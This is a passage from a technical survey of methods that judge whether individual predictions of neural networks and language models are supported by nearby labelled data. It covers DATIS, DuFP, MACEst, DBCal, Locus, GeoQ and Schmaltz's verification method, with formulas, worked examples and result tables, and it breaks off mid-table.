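- "I know", if every neighbour has the predicted label;
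- "I may know", if some neighbours have the predicted label and others don't;
- "I don't know", if no neighbour has the predicted label, or if any of the chosen layers has no neighbours at all.

The radius controls how often each rating occurs. A very small radius leaves every ball empty, so every rating is "I don't know", while a very large one puts examples of all the classes in every ball, so every rating is "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the radius that gave the most "I know" ratings on validation data.

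They tested the ratings on ordinary inputs and on inputs made largely meaningless by random noise. For comparison, they rated predictions using nearest neighbours and a threshold on the softmax probability. They adjusted both alternatives to give roughly as many "I know" ratings as the ball on ordinary inputs. The table shows the share of predictions rated "I know".

| Data | Inputs | Softmax threshold | Nearest neighbours | Fixed-radius ball |
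|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a power grid | Ordinary | 66.1% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| Stability of a power grid | Heavy noise | 93.3% | 77.6% | 0.1% |
| Italian power demand | Ordinary | 89.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Italian power demand | Heavy noise | 79.6% | 71.8% | 0.1% |
| Iris flowers | Ordinary | 88.9% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Iris flowers | Heavy noise | 80.0% | 82.2% | 17.8% |

The ball rejected nearly all the noisy inputs in the two power data sets. On the grid data, heavy noise made the other two methods more likely to give an "I know" rating, and fewer than half of the predictions with that rating were right.

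The ball was less helpful with milder noise. On grid data with moderate uniform noise, it rated 33.1% of predictions "I know", compared with 75.4% for nearest neighbours, but the predictions it rated this way were no more accurate (73.8% compared with 74.8%).

This check can also reject many correct predictions on ordinary inputs. For traffic signs, it rated 48.8% of predictions "I know", and 99.9% of those were correct, but 95% of the remaining predictions were also correct.

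Part of the difficulty is that one radius has to suit the whole feature space, like the single bandwidth of a kernel density estimate. Virani and colleagues tried switching to the nearest neighbours whenever the ball was empty, but this gave results similar to those from using nearest neighbours throughout. The switch removes the ball's main benefit, which is showing when there is no similar data.

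The ratings also don't account for the number of neighbours. A prediction of "healthy" is rated "I know" if its only neighbour is healthy, but "I may know" if it has forty healthy neighbours and one faulty one. "I don't know" can mean either that there are no neighbours or that they all contradict the prediction. An operator would probably want to distinguish these cases, since the second is evidence of an error.

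### Ranking inputs for testing

Software engineers have also adopted class-wise support scores to choose which inputs to label. They often have many unlabelled inputs but can label only a few, so they try to pick those that the network has probably misclassified. To do this, they only need to rank the inputs by score and don't have to set a threshold.

One such method, DATIS (distance-aware test input selection), gives closer neighbours more weight. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, describe how it works. For each of the k nearest training examples, DATIS computes a weight from the distance D between its activations and those of the new input:

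w = exp(−D² / τ),

where τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The support for a class is the total weight of the neighbours with that label, divided by the total weight of all k neighbours. The final score is the support for the strongest other class divided by the support for the predicted class, so a high score suggests an error.

Suppose τ = 1 and a reading has three neighbours. Two are healthy, with squared distances of 0.5 and 1, and one is faulty, with a squared distance of 1. The weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.37, so "healthy" has 73% of the support and "faulty" has 27%. A prediction of "healthy" scores 0.37 / 0.98 = 0.38, while a prediction of "faulty" scores 0.98 / 0.37 = 2.65.

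Like the trust score, this ratio can hide a lack of nearby data. Suppose one neuron is silent for every training example but has an activation of 5 for the new input. This adds 5² = 25 to every squared distance, which shrinks every weight by the same factor. That factor cancels out when DATIS divides by the total, so the score does not change. The trust score would fall from 2 to 1.06 if the original distances were 1 and 2, because they would become 5.10 and 5.39.

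### Two competitors that combine other information

MetaSel is for fine-tuned networks, which engineers make by taking an existing network and continuing its training on a smaller set of data from a new setting. It trains a small additional network on labelled examples to predict when the fine-tuned network will be wrong, and doesn't use the labels of neighbours. The additional network's inputs include the logits of both the original and the fine-tuned network, the differences between them, and a novelty score from each.

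Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested MetaSel on 68 fine-tuned image networks. They divided the number of errors each method found by the most it could have found within the labelling budget. If there are 300 errors and the budget covers 100 images, a method can find at most 100 errors, so finding 60 gives 60%.

They examined 23 of the networks in detail, with budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the images, for a total of 92 comparisons. Among the ten existing methods, DATIS was best in 27 comparisons, and a method that combines the network's uncertainty with disagreement among several separately trained networks was best in 43. On average, MetaSel closed between 27.7% and 33.35% of the gap between the best existing method and finding every possible error, depending on the budget. If the best existing method found 70% of the possible errors, closing 30% of the gap would raise the figure to 79%.

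This shows that neighbours' labels are useful, but that other information can be more useful when available. A network trained from scratch has no earlier version for MetaSel to compare it with.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, combined output probabilities and distances with descriptions of what each image contains. Their method estimates how often the network fails on training images that show a particular concept. When 1 to 5% of the images were selected, it improved the detection of distinct faults by an average of 10 to 19% over the next-best method, depending on the data set. DATIS was one of the five methods in the comparison. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues note that neighbour-based scores have sometimes detected more faults than output probabilities, but are slower on large data sets.

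### Combining the ratio with the distance

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DuFP, a method that addresses the weakness of ratios. DuFP estimates the density of each class separately, using nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer, and computes two scores from these densities.

The ambiguity score compares the predicted class with its strongest competitor. Let r be the distance from the new input to the kth-nearest example of the predicted class, R the same distance for the competitor, and d the number of activations. DuFP sets k in proportion to the size of each class. If the classes are equally large, then

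ambiguity = (r / R)ᵈ.

The trust score is closely related, but it inverts the ratio and uses the closest example instead of the kth. If the classes differ in size, DuFP multiplies its ratio by the size of the competing class divided by the size of the predicted class. A prediction of "faulty" is therefore more doubtful if faulty pumps are rare.

The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class, so it is proportional to rᵈ. It measures how far the input is from examples of that class, regardless of how far it is from other classes.

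With two coordinates and classes of equal size, distances of 1 and 2 give an ambiguity of 0.25, and so do distances of 100 and 200. But the atypicality is 10,000 times higher for the larger distances, so the combined score can differ between the two inputs.

DuFP takes the logarithms of the ambiguity and atypicality scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the whole test set, and usually weights them 80% and 20%, respectively. When the classes are the same size, the rescaling also cancels d. The ranking therefore depends on distances and doesn't require accurate density estimates in a high-dimensional space.

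Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image datasets and two text datasets, using ordinary, corrupted and deliberately altered inputs. DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 tests and second in the other four, for an average rank of 1.2. The ranking step of DATIS averaged 7.9, worse than two simple measures that each averaged 5.8 and use only the network's output probabilities. One of these is the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities.

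The next table shows the results on ordinary inputs. The measure, APFD (average percentage of fault detection), is higher when errors appear earlier in the ranking. A random order gives about 50. The best possible value depends on the number of errors, so it can be calculated from each network's accuracy.

| Data | Margin | DATIS ranking | DuFP | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 96.2 |
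| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 90.2 |
| House numbers | 88.8 | 81.8 | 90.9 | 97.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 94.4 |
| News articles | 85.0 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 96.7 |
| Wikipedia entries | 90.8 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 99.5 |

DuFP beats the margin on all six data sets, but by less than half a point on ImageNet-100. DATIS does worse than the margin on five of the six, but does best of all the methods on Wikipedia entries. DATIS may have done better in the MetaSel experiments partly because those results cover only the first 1 to 10% of the ranking, while APFD covers all of it. The margin took less than 0.1 seconds on every data set, while DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes.

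When Li and colleagues varied the weights, a mixture of atypicality and ambiguity generally gave the best results, with ambiguity contributing most of the signal. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and relatively few examples of each, the atypicality weight that worked best on validation data was only 1%. With that weight, DuFP depends almost entirely on the ratio and largely loses its protection against inputs that are far from every class.

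The rescaling would also need to change before an operator could use DuFP to flag individual predictions. It uses the lowest and highest values in the test set, so an input's score depends on which other inputs are in the set. One extreme input can compress the other inputs' atypicality scores. A version for single inputs could use fixed limits from held-out data, along with a threshold for flagging.

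## The model's record of errors near the new input

The network may have been wrong on neighbouring examples even when their labels agree with its new prediction. To check, someone has to run the network on the labelled examples and record which predictions were right. Any model, including a language model, can have such a record once people have graded its past outputs. The record is most useful when it comes from examples held out of training.

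### Density and local fit in health care

A clinical model may perform well on average but badly on patients from another population or from a group with few training cases. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, look for such patients by combining Schulam and Saria's two criteria, which they call the density principle and the local fit principle.

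If a model does badly on diabetics, a new diabetic patient may still have hundreds of similar training cases. You can see the problem only by checking the local fit, meaning the model's accuracy on those cases.

The reliability score is separate from the model's own probability. A model might give a patient an 89% chance of having a tumour, while the reliability check gives that prediction a score of 0.7. Nicora and colleagues also describe an older approach that retrains the model with the new patient included and treats a change in the predicted probability as a warning. This is often too slow because the model must be retrained for every patient.

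*Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context* (Correia, 2025), a master's project report, compares methods that rely on clusters or distances alone with methods that combine the two principles, density and local fit. It tests them on predicting treatment decisions, predicting deaths from cardiovascular disease and forecasting hospital admissions. The combined methods generally had lower error rates among the predictions they rated as highly reliable, but one admissions forecast with a high reliability score had a large error, and another with a low score was accurate. This is only modest evidence for neural networks, because the report covers just three tasks and its machine-learning forecasts of admissions came from decision trees.

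### Adding up distance and errors

The method in *MACEst* puts distance and local errors into one formula, and it looks for neighbours among labelled examples that the model did not train on. It finds the k nearest and numbers them from the closest outwards, so that dᵢ is the distance to the ith. It then computes

K = Σ dᵢ / i,

ε = Σ 1 / dᵢ, counting only the neighbours that the model got wrong,

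score = α ε + β K.

A higher score means less confidence. The paper's formula for ε adds up the correct predictions, but its text describes adding up the incorrect ones, and only the second version gives a higher score for a worse record. The constants α and β set how much errors and distance count.

Suppose a pump reading has three held-out neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the network got the middle one wrong. Then K = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 and ε = 1/0.2 = 5. With α = 0.02 and β = 1, the score is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, a quarter of which comes from the error. If all three neighbours were ten times as far away, K would be 3, ε would be 0.5 and the score would be 3.01. The error would then contribute only 0.01, but the greater distances would make the score more than seven times as high.

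MACEst turns scores into probabilities by calculating one score per class, dividing each by the average over all classes, and giving classes with lower scores higher probabilities. It chooses α and β to minimise the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if 100 predictions have a confidence of about 80% and 70 are right, the gap for that group is about 10 percentage points.

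Dividing by the average brings back a weakness of the trust score. When none of the neighbours are errors, multiplying every distance by ten also multiplies every class's score by ten, and the division cancels this out, so the confidence stays the same however far away the neighbours are.

This did not matter in the paper's main test, where a random forest trained on handwritten digits classified images of random noise. Such images are about equally far from all ten digits, so no class stands out. Standard calibration methods, which only rescale the model's own confidence, gave about 30% of the noise images a confidence above 80%. MACEst gave almost none of them high confidence, and often returned about 10%, the level of a random guess. In another test, increasing amounts of noise reduced the forest's accuracy to about 10%. MACEst's average confidence fell with it, while the other methods'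 average confidence stayed near 50%.

MACEst's advantage mostly disappeared on ordinary test data. It was clearly best on two of seven data sets and did relatively poorly on text, probably because the distances were a crude measure of similarity between documents. According to the paper, any of the calibration methods will probably do when new data resembles the training data. MACEst also needs several thousand labelled examples. All these tests used random forests rather than neural networks.

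### The share of correct predictions among similar outputs

Hagen, Pazdernik and colleagues (2022), in *DBCal*, look for similar outputs instead of similar inputs. They take validation examples, place each one at the point given by the network's output scores, and estimate two densities there:

probability of being right = density of correct predictions / density of all predictions.

Suppose the network gave 20 of the 1,000 validated pump readings a "faulty" output between 0.6 and 0.7, and was right on 14 of them. It then has a 14/20 = 70% chance of being right on a new reading with an output in that range.

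The formula's ratio of densities has to be multiplied by the network's overall accuracy, because a density normally adds up to one over the whole space. The network was right on 960 of the 1,000 readings, so the density of correct predictions in this bin is 14 / (960 × 0.1) = 0.146, and the density of all predictions is 20 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.2. Their ratio is 0.73, and multiplying it by the overall accuracy of 0.96 gives the correct probability, 0.70. The correction is small here, but for a network that is right only half the time, the uncorrected ratio would be twice the true probability.

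Hagen and colleagues first tested the method on a network that had to tell which of two overlapping bell curves a number was drawn from. They used a histogram with 100 bins, and in every bin the calculated probability was within one percentage point of the actual accuracy. In a harder task, a network labelled each pixel in microscope images of lithium aluminate, a ceramic, as one of five structures, such as a grain or a void. A histogram no longer worked well with five output scores, so they estimated the densities from the 25 nearest neighbours. They used 32 images for the estimates and tested on eight others, where the expected calibration error was below 3%.

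In both tests the new data came from the same source as the validation data, and the method depends on that. A physically impossible vibration reading may produce an output of 0.95 for "faulty", and DBCal will then rate the prediction as reliable because ordinary readings with the same output were usually classified correctly. The method can correct overconfidence on familiar data, but it doesn't check whether the input is familiar. Like raw local accuracy, the ratio also doesn't show how many examples it is based on.

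### Error bounds for activation regions

*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) groups inputs by the network's internal activations, using the same on-off patterns as Cheng and colleagues' monitor. All inputs that produce the same pattern form a region. If the pattern covers every ReLU neuron, the network reduces to a single linear formula inside each region, so measuring each region's error separately is natural.

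A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far an observed error rate is likely to be from the true one. For a region with N examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

With δ = 5%, a region with 40 examples and two errors has a bound of 5% + 21% = 26%. With one example, the second term alone is 136%, so the bound is uninformative, and with no examples, the bound is infinite. This is a serious problem because, in a deep network, nearly every test input falls in a region without training examples.

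Ji and colleagues therefore also use examples from other regions, giving each example less weight the more its pattern differs from the new input's. If the two patterns differ in H neurons, the weight is exp(−H² / (2ρ²)). With ρ = 16, a typical setting for one of their networks, a difference of 16 neurons gives a weight of 0.61 and a difference of 48 gives 0.01. The new bound is the weighted error rate plus a term inversely proportional to the local density of examples.

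The bound can be very large, so Ji and colleagues take its logarithm and use it only to rank inputs. They calculate the bound from training examples and use validation data only to choose ρ and δ. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the network was not fitted to the examples used in the calculation, so the bound is not a real guarantee for new inputs. Image networks make few errors on their training data, so most of the differences in the bound between inputs probably come from the density term.

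The table shows the accuracy on the inputs that remain after discarding those with the highest bounds, averaged over thresholds that range from accepting almost no inputs to accepting all of them. VGG16 and ResNet50 are two standard image networks. The last column shows the accuracy when inputs are ranked by entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its output probabilities over the classes, instead of by the bound.

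| Data | Network | Accuracy on all inputs | Average after discarding by region bound | Average after discarding by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 72.9% | 90.2% | 91.6% |

Discarding the worst-supported inputs raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. Part of that average gain comes from strict thresholds that keep few inputs, so an operator who discards only a small share would gain less. Entropy did about as well and takes almost no computation. Ji and colleagues point out that their bound also works for networks whose outputs aren't probabilities, where entropy may not be available.

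### An upper limit for each error

The methods above rank predictions or estimate the chance that they are right. When a model predicts a quantity, such as a house price, the size of the error matters more. Locus, a method by Barreto and colleagues, estimates an upper limit on the error of each prediction and flags the prediction if that limit is more than the user can tolerate.

In one example, Locus checks a model of house prices in King County, Washington, with an error tolerance of $70,000. It starts with labelled sales that the price model did not train on and computes the model's error on each. It uses half of these sales to fit a second model, which predicts how large the price model's error is likely to be for a given house. For one house, the second model gave a 50% probability that the error was below about $25,000 and a 90% probability that it was below about $67,000. Locus accepted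 the price prediction, and the actual error was $12,970.

The price model valued another house at about $338,000, but it sold for $150,000. The estimated standard deviation of prices among such houses was only $17,000, so the prediction looked safe. Locus put the 90% limit on the error at $189,000 and flagged the prediction.

The second model may itself be too optimistic where it has few examples. To allow for this, Barreto and colleagues produce many slightly different versions of it. Each version gives its own probability that the error stays below a certain amount, and using one of the lower probabilities gives a more cautious limit. How low to go depends on r, the distance from the new input to the 50th-nearest example. They compare r with the same distance for the known examples and compute

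s = (r − median) / (90th percentile − median),

γ = 0.9 − 0.75 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The method then uses the version at position γ, counting from the lowest probability. With 100 versions, an input at the median distance gets about the 53rd lowest, and one at the 90th percentile gets about the 35th. For inputs much farther away, the position approaches but never falls below the 15th. If nearly all the versions give probabilities that are too high far from the data, this adjustment can't correct them.

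The other half of the sales serves as the calibration set. Suppose it has 999 sales, and 10% of errors are allowed to exceed their limits. For each sale, Locus computes the probability that the second model gave to an error no larger than the actual one. If the second model were accurate, about 900 of these probabilities would be below 0.90. If the 900th smallest is instead 0.94, the second model tends to underestimate errors, so Locus sets the limit for each new house at the second model's 94% level for that house. A new house is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the calibration sales, so its error has at least a 90% chance of staying within the limit. This holds even if the second model is poor, as long as the new houses come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

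### What the guarantee allows

Locus accepts a prediction if its limit is no higher than the tolerance. An accepted prediction with an excessive error must therefore have exceeded its own limit, which happens for at most a share α of all inputs. So

P(accepted and error above tolerance) ≤ α.

The guarantee limits accepted predictions with excessive errors as a share of all inputs, including those that Locus flags. The fewer inputs Locus accepts, the weaker the guarantee is for the accepted predictions, which are the ones the user will rely on. With α = 5% and 1,000 inputs, the guarantee allows an average of up to 50 accepted predictions with excessive errors. That is 10% of the accepted predictions if Locus accepts 500 inputs, half if it accepts 100, and all of them if it accepts 50.

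Barreto and colleagues expect the share of bad predictions among the accepted ones to be about α or lower if the second model describes the errors well. This is an approximation, and no method can guarantee this limit at every input without further assumptions about the data.

They also give a way to guarantee an upper limit on the share of bad predictions among accepted predictions as a group, using additional labelled examples to choose the threshold, but it requires a lot of data. With 1,000 additional examples, 95% confidence and half of the inputs accepted, their formula can't certify a share below about 49%, even if none of the accepted predictions are bad. With 100,000 examples, the figure falls to about 5%. Much of this data is needed because the method compares many possible thresholds. If the user fixes one threshold beforehand and then finds no bad predictions among 500 accepted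 examples, a standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 0.6% at 95% confidence.

### Thirteen data sets

Barreto and colleagues tested Locus on 13 datasets, setting the tolerance so that about 30% of the predictions were bad in each. They first chose thresholds to accept about 70% of inputs and measured the share of bad predictions among those accepted. They compared Locus with an isolation forest, which scores how unusual an input is, and with an estimate of how much the true values vary among similar inputs. The table shows medians over 30 runs for the version of Locus whose second model is a small neural network. The last column shows how many inputs Locus accepts under its basic rule, with α = 10%.

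| Data | Bad: unusual inputs rejected | Bad: variable inputs rejected | Bad: Locus without neighbour distance | Bad: Locus with neighbour distance | Accepted under the basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 31.0% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 24.3% | 1.0% |
| Bike rentals | 30.1% | 28.4% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 13.8% |
| Concrete strength | 33.5% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Power plant output | 28.9% | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
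| Power grid stability | 31.5% | 29.4% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| House prices | 34.8% | 26.6% | 19.2% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| Medical spending | 36.4% | 24.8% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 31.7% |
| Protein structure | 28.0% | 27.4% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| School test scores | 29.1% | 29.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Superconductors | 24.0% | 25.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Wave energy farms | 34.8% | 23.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
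| Red wine | 30.2% | 28.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| White wine | 29.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 27.8% | 0.0% |

When unusual inputs were rejected, more than 30% of the accepted predictions were still bad on eight of the 13 data sets, which is no better than accepting inputs at random. Locus did much better on medical spending, house prices and superconductors. Its improvement was negligible for school test scores and power plant output, although Barreto and colleagues describe it as substantial on every data set.

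The comparison with variability also exaggerates Locus's advantage in some cases. On the wave energy data, the threshold on variability accepted 88% of the test inputs instead of 70%. If 30% of all predictions are bad and a check rejects only 12% of all predictions, even a perfect ranking leaves about 20% bad among those accepted. The 23.0% for variability in the table is close to that, so much of the gap to Locus's 8.8% comes from accepting more inputs.

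Accounting for the distance to the 50th neighbour never changed the result by more than 0.7 percentage points. This is expected because the test inputs came from the same distribution as the calibration data, and few of them can have been far from that data. The step is meant for inputs in sparse regions, and these tests provide little evidence about its effect there.

The basic rule accepted at least 9% of inputs on six data sets and practically none on five others. On the first six, only 1.9 to 4.5% of the accepted predictions were bad, far fewer than the guarantee allows. For house prices, Locus accepted 11.7% of inputs, so the guarantee would allow 85% of those predictions to be bad, but only 4.0% were. Another version of Locus, with decision trees as its second model, accepted almost none of the power plant predictions, and the median share of bad predictions among those it accepted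 was 100%, which the guarantee also allows.

All the models that Locus checked were random forests. The guarantee applies equally to neural networks, but the acceptance rates could be quite different.

### Support for the error estimate itself

An error estimate is also a prediction, and the model that makes it has its own limited data. In 2026, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a check on the estimate as well. Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, work with surrogates, networks that imitate slow scientific simulations. Their method estimates a surrogate's error at a new input as

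estimated error = average error at the nearest known inputs + correction.

The correction accounts for errors growing with distance. A second network predicts the correction from the direction and distance between the new input and its nearest known inputs, and from the average distance to 20 neighbours. Its target is the 95th percentile of the growth in error, so the estimate should usually be high enough.

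To learn how errors grow with displacement from the known data, Nguyen and colleagues usually leave out one cluster of training data at a time, as Schultz and colleagues do. They train a temporary surrogate on the rest and measure its errors on the left-out points. Each point gives one example of a displacement and the resulting growth in error.

GeoQ then compares a new input's displacement with those in this collection. If the average distance to the most similar ones is above the 95th percentile of the same measure within the collection, the method marks the error estimate as unsupported. An input can be far from every training example and still have a supported error estimate, if the left-out clusters contained points about as far away in a similar direction. The surrogate may be very inaccurate for such an input, but the user has evidence about how inaccurate it is.

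The next table shows how often the estimate was at least as large as the actual error. The figures for unsupported estimates can be calculated from the other columns.

| Problem | Supported estimates | Large enough: all | Large enough: supported | Large enough: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function of one variable | 58% | 80% | 100% | about 53% |
| Chaotic wave equation | 90% | 87% | 89% | about 66% |
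| Ten-day weather forecasts | 100% | 90% | 90% | none to count |
| Mixing of two gases after a shock wave | 96% | 100% | 100% | about 100% |

The check was most useful on the function of one variable, where Nguyen and colleagues trained the surrogate on the middle half of the range and tested it on the whole range. Nearly half of the unsupported error estimates were too low, but none of the supported ones were. A standard conformal method, which used the same error margin everywhere, covered only 49% of the errors on this problem.

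On the weather forecasts, the check classified every estimate as supported because the new displacements resembled those in the collection. However, only 90% of the estimates were high enough, and the correction was meant to achieve 95%. The resemblance does not show whether the second network has learned the right correction for the new displacements.

The results also depend on how many groups the user divides the data into. On the wave equation, 87% of the estimates were high enough with five groups, but only 55% with two and 81% with twenty. With two groups, each temporary surrogate has only about half of the training data and may make quite different errors from the final surrogate. With twenty, the left-out points are too close to the remaining data to show how errors grow with distance. The support score can't reveal a poor choice because it compares displacements, not the errors of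 the temporary and final surrogates.

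## Labelled past answers as support for language models

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer mechanics' questions about pumps, and engineers have graded 1,000 of its past answers as right or wrong. When a mechanic asks something new, the company can look up the most similar questions in that set and see which ones the model answered correctly.

Text has no natural coordinates, so the operator first needs an embedding of each question. This is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a network called an encoder computes from the text. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity,

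cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A question can also have many right answers. "Close the inlet valve first" and "shut off the inlet before anything else" are the same advice, so comparing the assistant's answer with its neighbours' answers word by word would not work. Grading each past answer and comparing the grades is simpler.

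Most users cannot search the text that the language model was trained on, and searching it might not help much. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) found that similarity to the training text was related to performance when the same task appeared in different languages, but not across the varied tasks of a common benchmark. The methods below therefore look for support in a smaller set of labelled examples that the user owns.

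### Similarity, distance and magnitude

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) proposed a method for tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether a statement is true. The method adds a small network, the adaptor, on top of the language model and trains it on the user's labelled examples, leaving the language model unchanged. The adaptor condenses the language model's internal activations into 1,000 numbers and computes a score for each class.

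For a new input, the method sorts the training examples by the distance between their condensed activations and the input's. Starting from the nearest, it counts the examples that the adaptor classified correctly and that share the new input's predicted class, and it stops at the first example that fails either condition. This count is the *similarity*, q. If the nearest example passes, the second fails and the next 98 pass, q is only 1, although local accuracy over those hundred examples could be 99%.

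To calculate the *distance*, d, the method finds how far the input is from its nearest training example, then works out what share of held-out examples were farther from theirs. It does this separately for each true class, and d is the lowest share. If the shares are 70% for true statements and 60% for false ones, d is 0.6. An input farther away than every held-out example has d = 0. Held-out examples with q = 0 don't count towards these shares.

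The *magnitude* is the adaptor's ordinary class score, z. Softmax would raise e, about 2.718, to the power of each score. Schmaltz replaces e with 2 + q and multiplies the exponent by d:

probability of class i = (2 + q)^(d zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d z_c),

where the sum runs over all classes c. Setting q = e − 2 and d = 1 gives softmax again. With two classes whose scores are 3 and 0, the probability of the first class is as follows.

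| Similarity q | Distance d | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | | 0.953 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.799 |
| Any | 0 | 0.5 |

With q = 0, the first probability is 2³ / (2³ + 1) = 8/9. When d = 0, both powers equal 1, so the output is an even split no matter how high the score or the similarity is, a protection that credibility from layer-wise neighbours lacks.

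The probability is still 0.889 even when q = 0, meaning the nearest training example either has a different predicted class or was misclassified. A single match raises the probability above 0.95. Because the matches are training examples, q may overstate how well the adaptor does on new examples.

### From probabilities to accepted predictions

A later calibration step addresses part of this problem with the held-out data. Schmaltz first ranks the new input's probability for its predicted class among those of the held-out examples that truly belong to that class. If v is the share with a probability no higher than the new one, the rescaled similarity is

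v × ln(2 + q).

With v = 0.9 and q = 8, the rescaled similarity is 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.07. The method then lowers v to allow for limited data, using a standard bound on how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. At the 95% level, it subtracts √(3.69 / 2n) from v, or about 0.04 when n is 1,000, which reduces the rescaled similarity to 1.97. Here n is the number of held-out examples of the class whose rescaled similarity is no higher than the new input's, rather than the number of examples near the input, so treating n as the amount of relevant evidence is an assumption.

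Next, the method raises a cutoff on the rescaled similarity until, in every class, about 95% of the remaining held-out examples have a calibrated probability of at least 0.95 for their true class. Schmaltz repeats the whole procedure ten times with different random splits and raises the cutoff further if the results vary. A new prediction must pass both this cutoff and a probability threshold for its class.

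The cutoff was 1.004 for judging whether film reviews were positive and 2.447 for checking facts. Since v cannot exceed 1, a review needs at least one consecutive match and a factual statement needs at least ten. The input with a rescaled similarity of 1.97 would pass the cutoff for reviews but not the one for facts.

Schmaltz later simplified this step in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025). The new cutoffs require at least 53 consecutive matches for film reviews and about 95 for facts when the language model is Phi-3.5, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters. If no cutoff works, the method rejects every input, and the user can then conclude that the model is too weak or the data too limited for the chosen target.

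### Tests on unfamiliar text

Schmaltz tested the first version on three sets of text. For film reviews, Schmaltz trained the adaptor on part of a set of 18,000 labelled reviews and held out the rest. The tests used 1,583 similar reviews and 4,750 social media posts, which are shorter and cover other topics. For fact-checking, the labelled data were 6,000 statements built largely from templates. A language model wrote the 245 test statements, and people checked them.

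The target was 95% accuracy among accepted predictions, both for each predicted class and for each true class. The baselines were a threshold on softmax, temperature scaling (which rescales all the scores by one constant) and two conformal methods, APS and RAPS. The conformal methods accept an input when their set of possible answers contains only one answer. The table shows overall accuracy among accepted predictions, with the share accepted in brackets.

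| Method | Film reviews | Social media posts | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adaptor, no check | 96.8% (100%) | 69.3% (100%) | 62.9% (100%) |
| Softmax threshold | 98.9% (87%) | 86.1% (46%) | 82.8% (40%) |
| Temperature scaling | 99.0% (84%) | 87.4% (41%) | 87.9% (37%) |
| APS | 98.3% (92%) | 79.5% (62%) | 75.0% (57%) |
| RAPS | 98.1% (92%) | 78.6% (63%) | 76.1% (55%) |
| Schmaltz's method | 99.6% (65%) | none accepted | 100% (13%) |

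All the methods met the overall target on familiar reviews, and Schmaltz's method accepted the fewest predictions. On the unfamiliar text, every baseline fell well short of 95%, while Schmaltz's method rejected most or all of the predictions. Rejecting everything meets the target by Schmaltz's definition. But the adaptor was right on 76.8% of the social media posts, so the check rejected thousands of correct predictions along with the errors.

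The perfect score on factual statements comes from about 32 accepted predictions. Even with 32 correct out of 32, the true accuracy could be as low as 91%, at 95% confidence. Every accepted prediction was that a statement was true, so the method would not help find false claims here.

The follow-up tests used Phi-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters. On social media posts, the simplified method accepted fewer than 1% of predictions with Phi-3.5 and about 2% with Mixtral. A new baseline, which treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain, accepted about 12% of predictions with Mixtral. Of those, 96% were right, although only 79% of the accepted "negative" predictions were.

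On factual statements, the method found no cutoff that met the 95% target for Mixtral, so it rejected every prediction. With a 94% target, it accepted about 19% of predictions, and 96% of those were correct. However, only about ten of the accepted predictions were "false", and 80% of those were correct. A target met on the held-out data can still be missed for one class on new data.

Schmaltz, who carried out all of these tests, works at Reexpress AI, which publishes software implementing the method. The software must store the condensed activations of every training example so that it can search them. This lets users inspect the matching examples and add newly labelled ones without retraining the adaptor.

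### GPT-4o through an interface

Users can't access the internal activations of many commercial models, so Schmaltz also tested the first version on GPT-4o using only its text and the probabilities of the words it chose. GPT-4o had to return an answer letter, a stated confidence and a short explanation. The adaptor received seven numbers. Three were the average word probabilities for each of those parts. The other four were slots for the possible answers, and the stated confidence went in the slot for the chosen letter.

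The labelled data contained 102,000 multiple-choice questions. The tests used MMLU, a standard exam covering many subjects, and the four-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Without a check, GPT-4o was right on 83.2% of the MMLU questions and 64.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

| Accepted by | MMLU: correct | MMLU: accepted | MMLU-Pro: correct | MMLU-Pro: accepted |
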